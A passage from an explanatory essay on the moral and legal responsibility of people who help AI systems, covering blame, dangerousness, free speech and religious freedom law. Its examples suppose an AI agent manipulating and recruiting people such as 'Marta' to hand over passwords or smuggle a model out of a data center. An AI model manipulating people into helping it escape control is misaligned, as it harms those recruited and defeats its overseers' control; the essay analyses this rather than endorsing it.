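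Holding someone else responsible doesn't automatically make the convert less to blame. In *When The AI Says To Kill*, McHugh (2026) asks who should be accountable if an AI incites someone to violence. If the developer ignored signs that its agent was recruiting people, both the developer and Marta could be seriously to blame, just as a bank robber's guilt doesn't reduce the getaway driver's.

### Blame, punishment and danger

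Hart explains in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that advanced legal systems make punishment for serious crimes depend partly on the person's state of mind. People who were unconscious, or mistaken about the physical consequences of what they were doing, are not liable, which protects the deceived freelancer. But believing that a crime is morally right is generally no defense, because otherwise the law would bind only people who agreed with it. A court could convict Marta even if Rosen were right that she was not to blame, though a judge might give her a shorter sentence because the agent had manipulated her.

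Sincere belief can also make the legal consequences worse. British terrorism law covers some serious attacks on electronic systems if the attacker aims both to influence the government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious or ideological cause. A contractor who sabotaged a network only for money would lack the second aim, and Marta would probably lack the first because she acted in secret.

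How dangerous someone is may have little to do with how much they are to blame. The freelancer will probably stop on learning the truth, and the engineer will stop if someone removes the threat. A convert with severe delusions may be the least to blame of those who knew they were helping an AI system, but the most likely to try again. The company can cancel the convert's passwords, and a doctor may be able to treat the illness, without anyone deciding that the convert deserves to suffer. Doctors similarly isolate people with dangerous infections to protect others, without blaming them for being ill.

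This reasoning does not justify locking people up for their beliefs. If one successionist in 100 would ever act, detaining 1,000 of them would mean imprisoning 990 people who would never act in order to stop ten. Restricting access to a few sensitive systems does far less harm to people who would never have misused that access.

### Believing, preaching and acting

Harman's view implies that people can be to blame for a belief even if they never act on it, but that doesn't mean a government may punish them for it. Human rights law absolutely protects the freedom to hold a belief, so Marta is free to believe that AI should replace humanity, and to worship AI.

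She may also tell other people. In the United States, under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Publishing an essay on why AI deserves to inherit the Earth is legal, and so is saying that somebody ought to free a particular system. But asking a particular engineer to hand over a password tonight is soliciting a crime. Many other democracies restrict speech more, but they also protect argument about unpopular ideas.

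The law on religious freedom similarly distinguishes belief from conduct. In Reynolds v. United States (1879), the Supreme Court upheld the bigamy conviction of a Latter-day Saint who considered plural marriage a religious duty. It ruled that laws may not interfere with religious belief but may interfere with religious practices. The European Convention on Human Rights likewise allows governments to limit how people practice a religion when this is necessary for purposes such as public safety. A church could therefore hold services for an AI it considers a god, but its members would have no religious right to smuggle the AI out of a data center.

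These rights mostly restrict governments, so a private company has more freedom to decide whom it trusts. An AI developer could reasonably deny access to an employee who said they would leak a model if it asked them to, because the employee has stated what they would do. That reason doesn't apply to an employee who only thinks that AI systems may deserve rights.

The legal protection for a chatbot that preaches is less clear. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts agree, legislators could ban chatbots from recruiting followers for themselves without restricting human preachers. Users might object that they have a right to hear a chatbot's output, regardless of who or what counts as the speaker.
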